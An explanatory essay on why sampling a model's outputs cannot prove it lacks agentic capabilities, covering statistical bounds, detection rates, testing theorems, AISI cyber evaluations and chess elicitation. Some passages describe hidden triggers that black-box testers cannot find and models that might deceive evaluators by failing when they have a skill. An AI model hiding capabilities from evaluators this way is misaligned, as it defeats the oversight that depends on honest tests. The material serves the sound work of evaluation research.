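# Why sampling a model's outputs cannot establish that it lacks agentic capabilities

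## What does it mean to say that a predictor lacks agentic capabilities?

A predictor is an AI model trained to predict data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting, for example by booking a flight or by finding and fixing a fault in a program. People often describe predictors as non-agentic, and some researchers want to build powerful predictors because a system that only predicts should be safer than one that acts. Finding no planning or pursuit of goals in a model's outputs does not establish that the model lacks these abilities, though people commonly call predictors non-agentic on this basis.

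### How outputs become actions

The language models behind today's chatbots start out as predictors. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) describes such a "base" model as taking in a stretch of text and returning a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. For example, if the model gives "the" a probability of 0.2 and then gives "cat" 0.1, the pair gets 0.02. Training lowers the model's average surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to text that people wrote. That average equals the gap between the model's distribution and the true distribution of human writing (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), plus a constant that no model can reduce, so the objective measures how well the model matches human writing and does not include completing a task or producing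 a result in the world.

To produce text from a language model, a program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Sampling means giving a model prompts and recording the outputs of this procedure. Two runs on the same prompt can differ, because each run draws one text from a distribution over all possible texts. A video predictor works in roughly the same way, with frames in place of tokens.

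Sampled text has no effect until a person or a program acts on it. A scaffold is code around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated calls, so that its outputs become actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a computer interface and a web browser among these tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies an agent by its loop, which lets the system try something, see the outcome and change course.

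*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze experiment in which code turned a language model's text into movement. The researchers wrote each maze out as text, one token per cell, and asked the model for a single move up, down, left or right. The model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose training went well beyond prediction. The code moved a marker if the neighbouring cell was open and left it in place if there was a wall, then asked for the next move. A run ended when the marker reached the goal square, or after 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route needs.

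*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls code of this kind necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent. The model has to supply the agentic capability at issue here, which is the ability to choose and carry out a series of actions that brings about a goal in an environment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires more of an "AI agent", which must plan, adapt over several uncertain steps and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. Those requirements describe a working system, but a model can have the capability even if nobody has connected it to anything.

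Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do under given conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a tendency to hallucinate. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models misuse dangerous tools, separates the two by giving the model the tools and measuring only whether it chooses to misuse them. Sampling on everyday prompts also mostly records what the model tends to write, but people then read the result as a measure of what the model can do.

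### Three claims

"This predictor lacks agentic capabilities" can mean any of the following:

- the behaviour claim: under ordinary prompts, the model does not act as an agent;
- the capability claim: nobody could make the model act as an agent with a stated amount of effort;
- the goal claim: the model has no goals of its own.

A claim that a predictor lacks agentic capabilities has to state how much effort may go into producing them. Almost any large network could learn to play some game or run some errand if given unlimited further training, so without a limit the claim would be false of nearly all of them. The limit might be a month's work by two engineers on prompts and a scaffold, with or without fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). The claim also has to specify the full set of tasks it covers, since a model may be able to solve a maze but not book a flight.

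The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is close to this view. It counts a model that has been fine-tuned or given different tools as a version of the same model. It also defines "model elicitation" as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities and propensities, among other things, so that evaluators can measure the full range likely attainable. By that standard, a developer who has sampled only the bare model has examined one version of it, and not the most capable one.

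The behaviour claim can be true when the capability claim is false, as the history of chatbots shows. A base language model asked to book a flight may well continue the request as though it were a post on a travel forum. Levine notes that companies turn base models into assistants by training them further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. The successors of the first chatbots browse the web and run code. The behaviour claim was therefore largely true of those base models, but the capability claim was false at the level of effort available to an AI company. The later training may have added the skill rather than merely bringing it out. That matters a good deal for what the original model could already do, but the capability claim as stated is about what effort could produce.

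*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related point about scaffolds. Inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare language model's answers requires assuming that behaviour stays the same when the inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all change. The paper describes this assumption as strong and unsubstantiated, but it also describes its own evidence as preliminary and the question as still open.

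A predictor can also have no goals and still have agentic capabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no stake in the effects of its answers. The paper distinguishes predicting what agents will do from being an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects. It also states that its guarantees do not preclude using the model as part of an agentic system. For example, a short program could list the available actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to lead to some goal, and carry out the likeliest. The goal would be written in the program, where anyone could read it, and the predictor would have none, but the two together would act as an agent. The design is still a proposal, so this example is hypothetical, but it is coherent.

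A system that lacks skill may still have goals. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour, and that a system with misaligned goals could behave well whenever doing so served those goals.

### Agency by degrees

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree in *The Scientist AI*, written for LawZero, the research organisation behind the disinterested predictor. They base it on three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. For example, a scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that fits them. Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use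 of knowledge, including learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. They argue that removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk.

Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness more narrowly than everyday usage does. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with the standard log-likelihood objective has no such preference, because that objective follows from the process of making observations, but it gains one if its designers artificially double the weight on one class. A language model that reproduces the distribution of some body of human text is not goal-directed relative to that text. Fornasiere and colleagues add that scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards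 chosen results) can "easily" make it goal-directed. Even plain sampling often produces agentic behaviour when the prompt sets up a goal, because the model imitates humans, who are agents.

This account makes it hard to show by sampling that a model lacks agentic capabilities. A bare sampling test gives the model almost no affordances, and an ordinary prompt gives it no particular goal. These two pillars depend heavily on things outside the model's weights, and the tester has set both near zero. Both a highly intelligent predictor and a weak one would look unagentic under those conditions.

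### The dispute over measuring goals

The words "relative to that text" raise a further difficulty, because a preference only shows against some baseline. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement records only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this" predicts its choices well. In the standard example, a mouse in a maze keeps moving towards some cheese, and the hypothesis that it is after the cheese predicts its path.

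Without the cheese, every route is as good as every other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The same problem arises if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that technical fixes may handle such cases, for instance by first measuring what a system can do and then judging its choices against that.

Their other objections are harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it would take the same path in each case. If there is a second mouse in the maze, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To find out which, an observer must model each mouse's model of the other, and the computation grows exponentially. They raise similar objections to inferring goals from a model's internal states. Levine reports a related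 mathematical result that, without further assumptions, an agent's behaviour cannot determine both its goals and its beliefs about the world, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

The maze experiment is a real example of this ambiguity. When Arghal and colleagues put a key in a maze with no door, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. They interpreted the key as a distractor. Someone else could say the model had a weak goal of collecting keys, and we couldn't rule that out from these numbers alone.

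If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, the claim that a model has no goals would have to mean something like "no goal on a given list, within a given model of the environment, predicts the outputs better than a given baseline does." Researchers can test that, but the answer may change with the list or the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard write, "Absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence." The same dependence weakens confident claims that a model does have goals.

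Their conclusion probably goes further than their argument supports. Even if we can't tell which cheese the mouse is after, a chess engine still differs from a pair of dice in how goal-directed it is, and they accept that goal measures may be useful heuristics. The modest version of the argument still makes an unqualified claim about a model's goals hard to defend. It weakens claims about behaviour and capability much less, because the tester supplies the goal. Anyone can check whether the marker reached the goal square without deciding what the model's goal was.

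One way to define the claim that a predictor has no goals is by what causes its outputs. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses "cares" in a minimal sense: a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence the outputs. Evidence for or against caring in this sense would come largely from how the developers trained the model, and reading samples would add little.

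### Why a predictor might have the skill at all

This matters because a predictor can learn agentic skills from its training data. People write to persuade or to coordinate, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out, so a predictor trained on their text learns facts and also the patterns by which agents pursue goals through language.

Training a model to predict text can favour one that captures what the people described are trying to do. Suppose the text includes the record of a chess game between strong players. A model that captures only which moves are common will give the actual next move a modest probability. A model that also captures what a strong player would be trying to do will give it a higher probability, so its average prediction error will be lower. Over many such passages, training favours the second model. The same reasoning applies to video. When a woman reaches into a cupboard,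 what she does next depends on what she is looking for. Arghal and colleagues cite research on a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board that causally affected its predictions. However, knowing the state of a game falls some way short of being skilled at winning it.

It can be a short step from predicting an agent to acting like one. If a model assigns high probability to a strong player's next move, sampling from it will usually produce that move. Prediction and goal-directed action are also mathematically close. Levine describes a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over what an agent would like to observe. Choosing actions to minimise expected surprise under that distribution is the same as maximising expected utility, with the logarithm of the probability as the utility. A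 predictor does not choose actions this way on its own, but a scaffold could choose them.

This is a reason to expect some agentic skill in a good predictor of human data, but it does not show that any particular predictor has it. Surprise is averaged over all the data, and a model can reduce it a lot by learning grammar and stock phrases before predicting people's plans makes much difference. The skill a model could learn from the data is mostly that of ordinary people, whose text leaves out much of what they did. Evidence that a predictor has agentic skill would also not be enough to show that it has goals. Bengio and colleagues say only that imitating human writing "plausibly" leads to imitating human drives.

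### A thousand samples

Suppose the developers of a text predictor want to know whether it has agentic capabilities. They draw 1,000 typical user prompts, sample one output for each, and ask reviewers to look for any competent pursuit of a goal, such as a workable plan with steps that follow from it. The reviewers find none, so the developers announce that the model lacks agentic capabilities.

For prompts like those, the 1,000 outputs are fair evidence for the behaviour claim, but they don't establish the capability claim, for three reasons. The skill may depend on a trigger, a feature of the input that occurs so rarely among such prompts that 1,000 draws missed it. It may appear only under a kind of prompt that the developers never sampled, in which case more draws from the same source would not help. Or the developers may have set the right task with a clumsy prompt, or without the tools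 and memory that a scaffold supplies, so that the model failed at something it can do.

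## How much do repeated failures show?

A single success can prove that a model has a capability. If a language model finds its way through a large maze it has never seen, it can do so, even if it failed on all its other runs. The main exception is luck, since random moves also reach the goal square now and then, but evaluators can rule this out by repeating the success. A claim that the model lacks the capability covers every prompt and every run, including those nobody tried, so no list of failures can prove it.

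Computer scientists knew about this asymmetry long before language models existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) describes a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications (about 18 quadrillion), and trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treated the circuit as a black box was limited to what Dijkstra calls "testing by sampling", which could miss whole classes of critical multiplications. He concluded that tests can reveal the bugs in a program but can never "show their absence".

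Testing can show that a function has no bugs if it has few enough inputs to try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A language model has far too many possible prompts for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens, and today's models accept prompts thousands of times longer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accordingly lists upper bounds on capabilities among the things evaluations cannot establish.

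### The bound after n failures

Failures do put a limit on how often a model succeeds under the conditions of the test. Suppose the model succeeds with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. Then n trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, evaluators discard any value of p that would have made a result like theirs less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

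p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound after zero successes, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) traces to 1934. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, Kaur (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the zero-success case.

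After 10 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on a model's success rate is 25.9%, so a model that succeeds on one run in four could still have produced them. After 1,000 failures, the bound is 0.3%. A popular model may answer a million similar requests in a short time, and at that rate it would succeed about 3,000 times. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million failures in a row, unless a method for forecasting rare behaviours can replace some of them.

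The 5% convention means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run of failures this long would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how plausible the skill was before anyone ran the test.

### Which prompts the bound covers

The p in the formula is an average over the distribution of prompts the testers sampled. The developers who sampled one output for each of 1,000 typical user prompts and found no competent plan can put the rate at or below 0.3% for typical user prompts. If their reviewers recognise only half of the workable plans, the upper bound on the rate of workable plans doubles to 0.6%. Kaur points out more generally that a measured rate depends on the model, the prompting method, the scoring rule and the sampling protocol, so it can change while the model stays the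 same.

Drawing 1,000 outputs from one prompt gives a bound for that prompt only. Suppose a model shows some skill reliably on one prompt in twenty and never on the others. A tester who picks a single prompt at random has a 95% chance of seeing nothing, whether they sample it once or 1,000 times. If the tester instead draws ten outputs from each of 100 prompts, the 1,000 outputs count as only 100 trials in this extreme case, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. In real cases, the effective number of trials falls somewhere between 100 and 1,000, since the outcome usually depends partly on the prompt and partly on the draw.

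Even a very large number of samples from typical user prompts cannot bound a model's success rate on prompts that users don't send, such as those an engineer would write to make the model act as an agent. Theorems about black-box testing give formal reasons for this limit.

### Three failures in a row

Long agentic tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators often have only a few attempts to judge from. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview is a trained agent, very different from a bare predictor, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts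 is the same for both.

If the true rate was 30%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of seeing them all fail and missing the capability. The true rate may also be far from 30%, since three successes in ten are compatible with anything from about 7% to about 65%. At 7%, even ten attempts would all fail roughly half the time.

No earlier model had finished the attack. The next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. If only finished attacks counted, it would score zero out of ten, the same as a model that couldn't take the first step. Counting steps is an easy improvement on counting completions, and a claim that a model lacks a capability leaves out most of what the evaluators saw if it rests only on completions.

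The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an attack on operational technology (computers that control physical equipment). AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anthropic may have added the skill in between, so the later success doesn't prove that the April version had it. But the April version's scores were still rising when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, which is a reason to think that it failed partly because of the limit.

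### How long tasks hide skill

Dijkstra observed that if each of N components of a program is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. The same calculation applies to a task in which every step has to go right. A model that is 90% reliable at each step of a 50-step task succeeds in about 0.5% of its runs (0.9^50). An evaluator who samples 100 runs therefore has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

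At 99% reliability per step, the same model would finish about 60% of its runs and would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. So a fairly small improvement in each step, from better training or a better scaffold, can make a capability obvious when it had looked absent.

Someone who wants the result can also keep trying, an option most evaluators don't have. At a 0.5% success rate, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Where failed attempts have few consequences and a success is easy to recognise, as with breaking into a poorly defended test server, a model that fails 199 times in 200 may still be useful to an attacker.

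The calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, and that one mistake ends the run. Real agents often notice an error and recover, which improves their chances, and some tasks contain a step that a given model always fails, so more attempts will not help. For AISI's 32-step attack, a constant reliability of 96.3% per step would give the observed 30% completion rate. If the first mistake ended each run, agents would complete about 18 steps on average. AISI observed an average of 22, but ten runs are too few to rule out the calculation's assumptions from that difference.

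A tester can partly solve this problem by testing steps separately, which shows whether a model that keeps failing a long task can do almost none of them or almost all of them. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a specific skill in isolation. Such tests can't replace the long task, because a model may do well at single steps but lose track of its plan over fifty of them.

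### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, sets out a test that evaluators' results must pass to support a negative finding. The test starts by assuming that the model succeeds at least as often as would matter for policy. Evaluators may conclude that the true success rate is lower only if results as poor as theirs would be unlikely under that assumption. The paper is listed for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. The listing doesn't give its type, but it is probably a workshop paper, and those usually get lighter review than main-conference papers.

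With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% standard, 299 failures in a row are enough to support a claim of absence. If one of the 299 trials succeeds, the result no longer meets the standard, because a model with a 1% success rate would succeed at most once about 20% of the time. The evaluators would then need about 470 trials in all, with no further successes. Ten trials can never be enough at this threshold, even if the model has no skill at all, because a model with a 1% success rate fails ten times in a row about 90% of the time. Statisticians call such a test underpowered. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

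Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which they say saves up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is absent. Evaluators check the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. They track how much more likely the results so far would be under a lower success rate than under a higher one. If the rates are 0.1% and 1%, each failure raises this ratio by about 0.9%, and each success divides it by ten. With a 5% chance of error in either direction, the evaluators declare the capability rarer than 1% when the ratio reaches 19, which takes about 325 straight failures. Each success along the way adds about 250 to the number of failures they need.

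Evaluators have to set the stopping rule before testing begins. If they run an ordinary fixed-length test, miss their target and then add trials until they reach it, they will clear models too often. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, calls this practice optional stopping.

Testing for many capabilities at once requires even more trials. If a model is exactly at the threshold on 20 separate capabilities and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this case, divides the 5% among the 20 tests. The bound for each capability then rises from about 3/n to about 6/n, so evaluators need twice as many trials to get the same bound. "Agentic capabilities" covers a long list of skills,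 so a developer who says a model lacks all of them needs these extra trials to support the claim.

### Silence as evidence

People are often right to conclude that something is absent. Someone who looks carefully around a small kitchen and sees no elephant has excellent evidence that there isn't one. A reader may therefore reasonably think that the argument so far is too hard on negative results.

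Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows when failing to find a skill is good evidence that the model lacks it. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the test would reveal the skill if the model had it, and assume that the test never reports a skill that isn't there. If the probability of the skill was 50% before the test, a negative result lowers it to (1 − d)/(2 − d). This is 9% if the detection rate is 90%, but 47% if the detection rate is 10%. The starting probability also matters. If there were good reasons to put it at 90%, a negative result from the test with the 90% detection rate would lower it only to 47%.

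Kaur applies the same rule to safety benchmarks in which no prompt draws out a harmful output. Suppose a model produces harmful outputs either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time, and testers give each rate a 50% chance of being the true one. After 520 clean outputs, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, it falls to about 7%. Clean results are therefore strong evidence against common behaviour but very weak evidence against rare behaviour. Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size is enough for sufficiently rare harms, and that people should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

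A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones helps far more than a longer test. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing campaign would draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, testers learn nothing from its failure. These figures are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to agentic skill. Failing one task that a capable model would almost certainly pass is stronger evidence of inability than thousands of casual prompts.

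How much repeated failures show also depends on whether the tests miss the skill for the same reason. Five tests that would each reveal the skill 10% of the time lower a 50% probability to 37% when all five end without finding it, if they miss it for unrelated reasons. If all five miss it because they use the same clumsy style of prompt, the last four add no evidence.

### What a failure counts against

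Some critics of behavioural tests argue that because people readily see minds in machines, a model's success at a task is no evidence of understanding, while its failure is strong evidence against it. Rushing (2024) rejects this combination in a philosophy preprint, *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. A person's confidence before a test has to equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a developer is 50% confident that a model can plan and expects it to fail a planning test 60% of the time. If failure would lower the developer's confidence to 30%, then success has to raise it to 80%. Someone who would lower their confidence after a failure but not raise it after a success could have lowered it without running the test.

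Rushing thinks that few critics would defend such a crude rule, so he builds a more careful one for them. On this rule, behaviour by itself is no evidence about an ability, but it becomes evidence once we take into account some theoretical feature that the ability requires, such as a connection between the model's words and things in the world. He proves that the rule has an absurd result, which is that failing a test makes a system more likely to have the feature. Even a rubbish bin would become more likely to have it by not answering our questions. Suppose that among systems with the feature, 80% of those that pass a test have the ability and 60% of those that fail do. Without the feature, the shares are 40% and 20%. If passing is no evidence overall, the share with the ability must be the same among systems that pass and systems that fail, say half. That requires 25% of those that pass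 to have the feature and 75% of those that fail to have it.

His own proposal is to judge behaviour by the best available causal account of how a system would come to produce it, and to revise the account when the behaviour is surprising. This is useful for interpreting a predictor's failures. When a base language model continues a request for a flight as though it were a post on a travel forum, its training explains the response whether or not it could have planned the booking, so the failure is very weak evidence that it couldn't. If the same model is given the records of many chess games in the usual notation and keeps continuing them with illegal moves, the failure is much stronger evidence of inability, because the games contain legal moves and imitation explains the errors much less well.

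Rushing also argues, less convincingly, against the milder rule that behaviour counts for very little unless theory gives a reason to take it seriously. If a test would rarely reveal a skill, failing it is very weak evidence that the skill is absent, as the fall from 50% to 47% shows. He also leaves aside models that deceive their evaluators. On the causal account, we would expect such a model to fail precisely when it had the skill.

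All of these judgements depend on the detection rate, which is how often the test would reveal the skill if the model had it. Developers can't estimate this rate from sampling alone, because a record of 1,000 failures looks the same whether the model lacks the skill or the test could never have revealed it. They need other evidence, such as results from the same test on a similar model that certainly has the skill. Even then, the estimate holds only to the extent that both models would show the skill in response to the same prompts.

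## Can a capability lie behind prompts that no test reaches?

Nobody can try every prompt, even every short one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish that a tester can skip, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^20 prompts would remain. Trying them at a million a second would take about three million years.

A skill can therefore be almost impossible to find by chance even if an enormous number of prompts elicit it. If 10^30 of all possible 20-token prompts elicited it, a tester drawing such prompts at random would need about 10^70 draws to hit one. Real testers choose prompts that they expect to work, look at the outputs and try again, but in the worst case even this doesn't help them much.

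### Two models with the same test record

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a theorem about models that read a string of n bits and answer 0 or 1. The task family is all 2^n inputs, and a tester wants to know how many of them make the model answer 1. In the paper, a 1 stands for a mistake, but the mathematics is the same if a 1 means that the model acts competently as an agent on that input. The count is then the number of prompts that bring out the skill.

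The proof compares an inert model, which answers 0 to everything, with a skilled model, which answers 1 on one block of neighbouring inputs and 0 everywhere else. The block is at a random position and contains 2M + 1 inputs, where M is the largest error the tester will accept in the count. The tester gets one of the two models, chosen by a coin toss.

Suppose the tester can make T queries. As long as every answer is 0, the tester has nothing to adapt to, so even an adaptive strategy queries a fixed list of T inputs. Each input falls in the block with probability about (2M + 1)/2^n, so the chance that any of them does is at most about T(2M + 1)/2^n. The theorem assumes that T(2M + 1) is at most 2^(n−2), so this chance is at most about one in four.

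At least three-quarters of the time, then, the skilled model produces the same record as the inert one, a list of T zeros. The tester has to report the same count for both, and no number is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1. If the count is M or less, it is wrong for the skilled model whenever the queries miss its block, which happens in at least 3/8 of all cases (half of three-quarters). If the count is above M, it is wrong for the inert model, which is half of all cases. Any strategy is therefore right at most 5/8 of the time, which is less than two-thirds. Picking queries at random doesn't help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones and each of those has the same limit.

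An arbitrarily complicated model might do anything on an input that nobody tried. Wu and colleagues show that the same limit on testing holds for very simple models. A circuit can hide the skill by checking whether its input, read as a number, lies between two fixed values, and the number of logic gates this takes grows in proportion to the input length n. A tester who knows that the model is small still can't rule the skill out, even with far more queries than the circuit has gates.

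There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs, roughly a thousandth of the number of three-token prompts. If the tester wants a count correct to within 1,000, the hidden block has 2,001 inputs, and about 137 million queries (2^38 divided by 2,001) are not enough for a reliable verdict. Wu and colleagues state their theorem for large n, but the counting works for any n. A tester who knew that the skill, if present, filled 2,001 neighbouring inputs could detect it with certainty by trying every 2,001st input. That would take about 550 million queries, only about four times the theorem's figure. Each extra bit doubles both query counts, and a 20-token prompt carries about 332 bits.

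The theorem limits counts over a whole task family. A tester can still show, with fairly few samples, that a model acts as an agent on fewer than one in a thousand inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and the same paper has positive results about estimating average performance. But a person needs only one working prompt to make the model act as an agent, so a low average doesn't establish that the model lacks the capability.

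### Rare in testing, common in use

A trigger that almost never occurs in testing may occur all the time after release. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Something similar could happen with a text predictor if its developers sample it on ordinary prose and a company then builds it into a coding tool, where nearly every input is a log of commands and their results. If the model's skill depends on that format, the trigger rate rises from near zero to near 100%.

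Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof of a theorem about probing a model's internals still contains an abandoned attempt at the calculation. The results below rely on shorter, more standard arguments.

If a share ε of test prompts contain the trigger, the 3/n bound implies that a tester needs about 3/ε samples for a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. If 1 in 100,000 prompts contains the trigger, that is about 300,000 samples.

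Srivastava then asks how well a passive tester, who draws samples from a fixed test distribution, can estimate what a model will do in deployment. The proof again compares two models that behave identically unless the trigger is present. Suppose that one never acts as an agent and the other does so whenever it meets the trigger. After m samples, any estimate of how often the model will act as an agent in deployment must, for at least one of the two, be wrong on average by at least

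(δ/4)(1 − ε)^m,

where δ is the trigger rate in deployment. (The general formula also multiplies this by the size of the difference in behaviour, which is 1 here.) With a test rate of 1 in 100,000, 10,000 samples and a trigger in half of all deployment inputs, the average error is at least 11 percentage points. This is a conservative figure. A tester who has never met the trigger can't tell a true rate of 0% from one of 50%, and a guess of 25% is off by 25 points in both cases.

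It is harder to hide a trigger from an adaptive tester, who can send any prompt and choose each one based on earlier answers. Srivastava therefore uses a random function to scatter the trigger over the inputs, so that every new input has the same chance ε of containing it, whatever the tester has learned. If ε is 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 queries have at most a 10% chance of finding the trigger. The lower bound on the average error after m queries becomes (ε/4)(1 − mε), or about two in a million here.

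That error is tiny because the scattering makes the trigger rare in deployment too. If every input has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing it, so do the inputs that users send. Srivastava notes this and adds that the larger error arises only if someone on the deployment side has information the tester lacks. The adaptive bound alone therefore gives no reason to expect a hidden trigger to be common in use. Srivastava also proves, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that a model can have a trigger present in every deployment input that no tester with realistic computing power and only black-box access can find.

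### A chess player in a text predictor

A trigger can also arise without anyone planting it. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the model the record of a game in progress in PGN, the standard notation for chess games, with a header that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. The model predicted the next move, and a small program played it on a chess site. Carlini, a casual player, lost to the model, which made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. Winning a game is a goal and a chessboard is a small environment, so the model and the program together showed a narrow agentic capability.

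GrantSlatton (2023), whose thread on X drew attention to the model, put its strength at around 1800 Elo, the rating of a strong club player. *Debunking the Chessboard*, a replication, used 878 games by four OpenAI models and estimated this one's rating at about 1750. It also found more errors than Carlini had. In 70 of 439 games (16%) against the chess engine Stockfish, the model wrote something other than a legal move at least once.

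In 49 of those 70 games, the model wrote "1-0", meaning that White had won. It was playing Black in 48 of them, and Black was clearly losing in 44, according to Stockfish's analysis. Written records often stop at such a point because the losing player resigns, and the prompt's header had already given the result as 1-0. The model's "1-0" was therefore quite a good prediction of the text, but the test counted it as an illegal move. Without these games, the share with illegal moves falls to about 5%.

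Much of the contrast in this story is between models, though people often tell it as a story about prompts. GrantSlatton had earlier reported that GPT-4, a chat model, could not play chess even with detailed instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct differ in their training, so the jump from "cannot play" to 1800 doesn't measure how much a better prompt can improve one model's play.

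Comparisons within a single model show a smaller effect. In early trials for *Debunking the Chessboard*, instructions like "You play a chess game" worked less well with the completion model than a bare game record did. In a cleaner test, Carlini gave the model chess puzzles with the moves of the real game that had led to each position, then gave it the same positions reached by legal but absurd moves. The model did only half as well on the absurd versions, whereas the route to a position makes essentially no difference to a conventional chess engine.

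Carlini suggests that the absurd moves may have led the model to predict how weak players would continue, in which case the prompt hid an intact skill. Or they may have made it lose track of the board, in which case it was less able to play from those prompts. A joke opening gives some support to the idea that it was imitating weak or unserious play. White brought the king out on the second move, a terrible choice, and the model did the same, as people do when they are playing for fun. Carlini stresses that the model was predicting the record of a game, not trying to win, so a tester who used only joke openings would have seen a very poor player.

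Later experiments suggest that chat models also had more chess skill than they usually showed. In 2024 the blogger dynomight tried 13 language models against Stockfish on its easiest setting, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than the others. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* lists four possible reasons: training for chat destroys the skill, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had seen more chess games, its architecture differed, or other kinds of training data had crowded out chess in the other models. Willison (2024) describes follow-up work in which giving a model three examples of positions with valid moves greatly improved its play. Having it repeat all the moves played before choosing the next one also helped. Three examples are far too few to teach a model chess, so it must already have had at least some of the skill.

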